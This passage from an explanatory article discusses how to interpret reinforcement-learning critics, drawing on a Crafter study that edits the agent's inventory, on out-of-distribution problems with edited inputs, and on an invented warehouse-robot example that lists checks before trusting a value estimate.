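Daswani and Leike write that the idea of a subjective expectation "only really makes sense" for agents that learn a model of their environment. Most of the critics in the table above belong to agents without such a model. Daswani and Leike tested their definition on people, using data from a smartphone gambling experiment. The happiness it predicted had an average correlation of 0.56 with the happiness people reported, compared with 0.59 for a model based on rewards alone. They call the result inconclusive. The experiment also doesn't test whether a trained critic's output works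 as an expectation, because they assumed that people predict future rewards from the average of past ones.

### Changing a critic's input in a survival game

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studies a PPO critic in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe, and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes. The critic's output started high and dropped to nearly zero as the agent completed achievements. Because the agent has no memory, the researchers suspected that the critic used the inventory to estimate how many rewards remained.

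One experiment tested whether the critic's output depends on the inventory. It used two observations from each of 10,000 episodes, one a fifth of the way through and one four fifths of the way through, and swapped their inventories while keeping everything else the same. In 89.1% of the pairs, both observations had a lower value with the late-game inventory than with the earlier one. This is strong evidence that the output depends on the inventory.

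The inventory swap doesn't show that the critic's new outputs are accurate. In normal play, an agent with a full inventory has usually earned most of the rewards already. The swap adds late-game tools to an early observation without changing what the agent has achieved. If someone gave the agent those tools in the game, without counting any new achievements, they could help it earn the remaining rewards sooner. The true value might then rise while the critic's output falls.

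The researchers also checked whether the critic combined facts correctly. A diamond is useful only if the agent has an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of 3,483 states, the critic's value was higher with both the diamond and the pickaxe than with either alone or neither. A critic that added a fixed amount for every visible diamond would be unlikely to pass this test so often. But all the states came from just before the agent collected a diamond, so the result doesn't show how accurate the critic's values are in states further from that point.

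Naderi and colleagues worked out the expected rankings from the game's rules rather than measuring returns from the edited states. They acknowledge that the critic's reliance on inventory can distort its values. The critic typically gave a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone. The training settings are another reason to measure returns, because with λ = 0.8, a reward ten steps away counts directly for only about 11% of its discounted value in the critic's target.

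In the study, the agent ended 69% of episodes by entering lava, and the critic's value estimate was negative in about 72% of the states just before it did so. The policy doesn't read the value estimate, so a negative estimate can't have directly caused the next move. The critic and policy learned from the same rewards, which could explain why low values and this behavior occurred together. Adding a penalty of 2 for death stopped the behavior, but it changed the rewards for both the critic and the policy.

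### When edited inputs fall outside the training data

Editing an input can create a combination of features that never occurred in training, so the critic has to extrapolate. If the output changes, the critic may have learned something about the edited feature, or the change may come from the input being unusual.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, discuss this problem for maps that highlight which parts of a game image affect a network's output. Researchers often make these maps by blurring or covering some pixels, which can create images the game could never produce. Atrey and colleagues write that the network's function "may not be well-defined" for such images. They recommend changing the game's underlying state instead and having the game draw a new image.

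Using only valid game images helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the input is familiar to the agent. Witty and colleagues changed Amidar's underlying state, so every image was valid. In one test, they filled in a single line segment before the game began, which left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. Its reward fell to about a tenth of the usual amount. In some of the altered games, the agent hardly moved, while the critic overestimated how much reward the agent would earn.

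An edit can also change more than the researcher intended. Moving an agent, for example, also changes its distance from every enemy. In Crafter, Naderi and colleagues replaced diamonds with stone, which they acknowledge isn't a neutral change because the agent can mine stone too. Crafter's inputs are lists of objects rather than pixels, so the edits don't create blurred images, but they can still create rare combinations of objects.

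Researchers can check how often similar inputs occurred in training and try edits that shouldn't matter. They can also run the policy from the edited state and see whether the return changes in the same direction as the critic's output. Such tests were rare in the studies Atrey and colleagues surveyed, where only three of 46 claims about agents based on highlighted images came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

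### Reading one high value

In this invented example, a robot in a simulated warehouse gets a reward of 1 for each package it delivers. The discount factor is 0.99, and 5% of the robot's moves are random. At one junction, its Double DQN critic outputs 12 for turning left and 9 for turning right. The value of 12 is about the discounted reward the robot would earn by delivering one package every eight steps forever, not a count of packages.

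Before saying that the robot expects 12, we can check for several possible artifacts:

| Possible artifact | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The output includes a bonus, a penalty or clipped rewards | Read how training computes the target | The target uses the original rewards and adds nothing |
| The estimates are diverging | Compare the output with the possible range and recent checkpoints | The range is 0 to 100, and the last five checkpoints gave 11.7 to 12.3 |
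| Taking the maximum has inflated the value | Turn left from this state 400 times, then follow the policy | The average return is 11.6, with a standard error of 0.2 |
| Uneven errors have changed the ranking | Do the same after turning right | The average return is 8.8, with a standard error of 0.2 |
| The critic is guessing about untried actions | Count similar turns in the replay buffer | There are about 2,000 left turns and 1,500 right turns |
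| The input is unusual | Check where the state came from | It comes from an ordinary episode, without edits |

The measured returns are the most important evidence, and they show that 12 is close to what the robot earns on average, including the effect of its random moves. The other checks help us decide whether to trust the critic at similar junctions where we haven't measured returns. If the left turn had returned 5 on average, the forecast would be wrong, but it would still make the robot turn left.

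We can confirm that the choice depends on the estimate by subtracting 4 from the output for turning left. The output falls from 12 to 8, and the robot then turns right except when it makes a random move. So the 12 is both an accurate forecast and the reason the robot turns left.

We still don't know whether the network represents the packages. Suppose we remove the packages from the left corridor in the simulator, and both the output and the average return fall to about 6. The output then depends on the packages or on something that disappears with them, such as a light on the shelf. Removing only the light would help tell which. If the output instead stayed at 12 while the return fell, the critic would probably have learned that the left corridor is usually good, whatever is in it.

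If the robot used PPO, its value network would give one estimate for the junction rather than one for each turn. That estimate could also be 12 and match the average return, but subtracting 4 from it after training would not change how likely the robot is to turn left.
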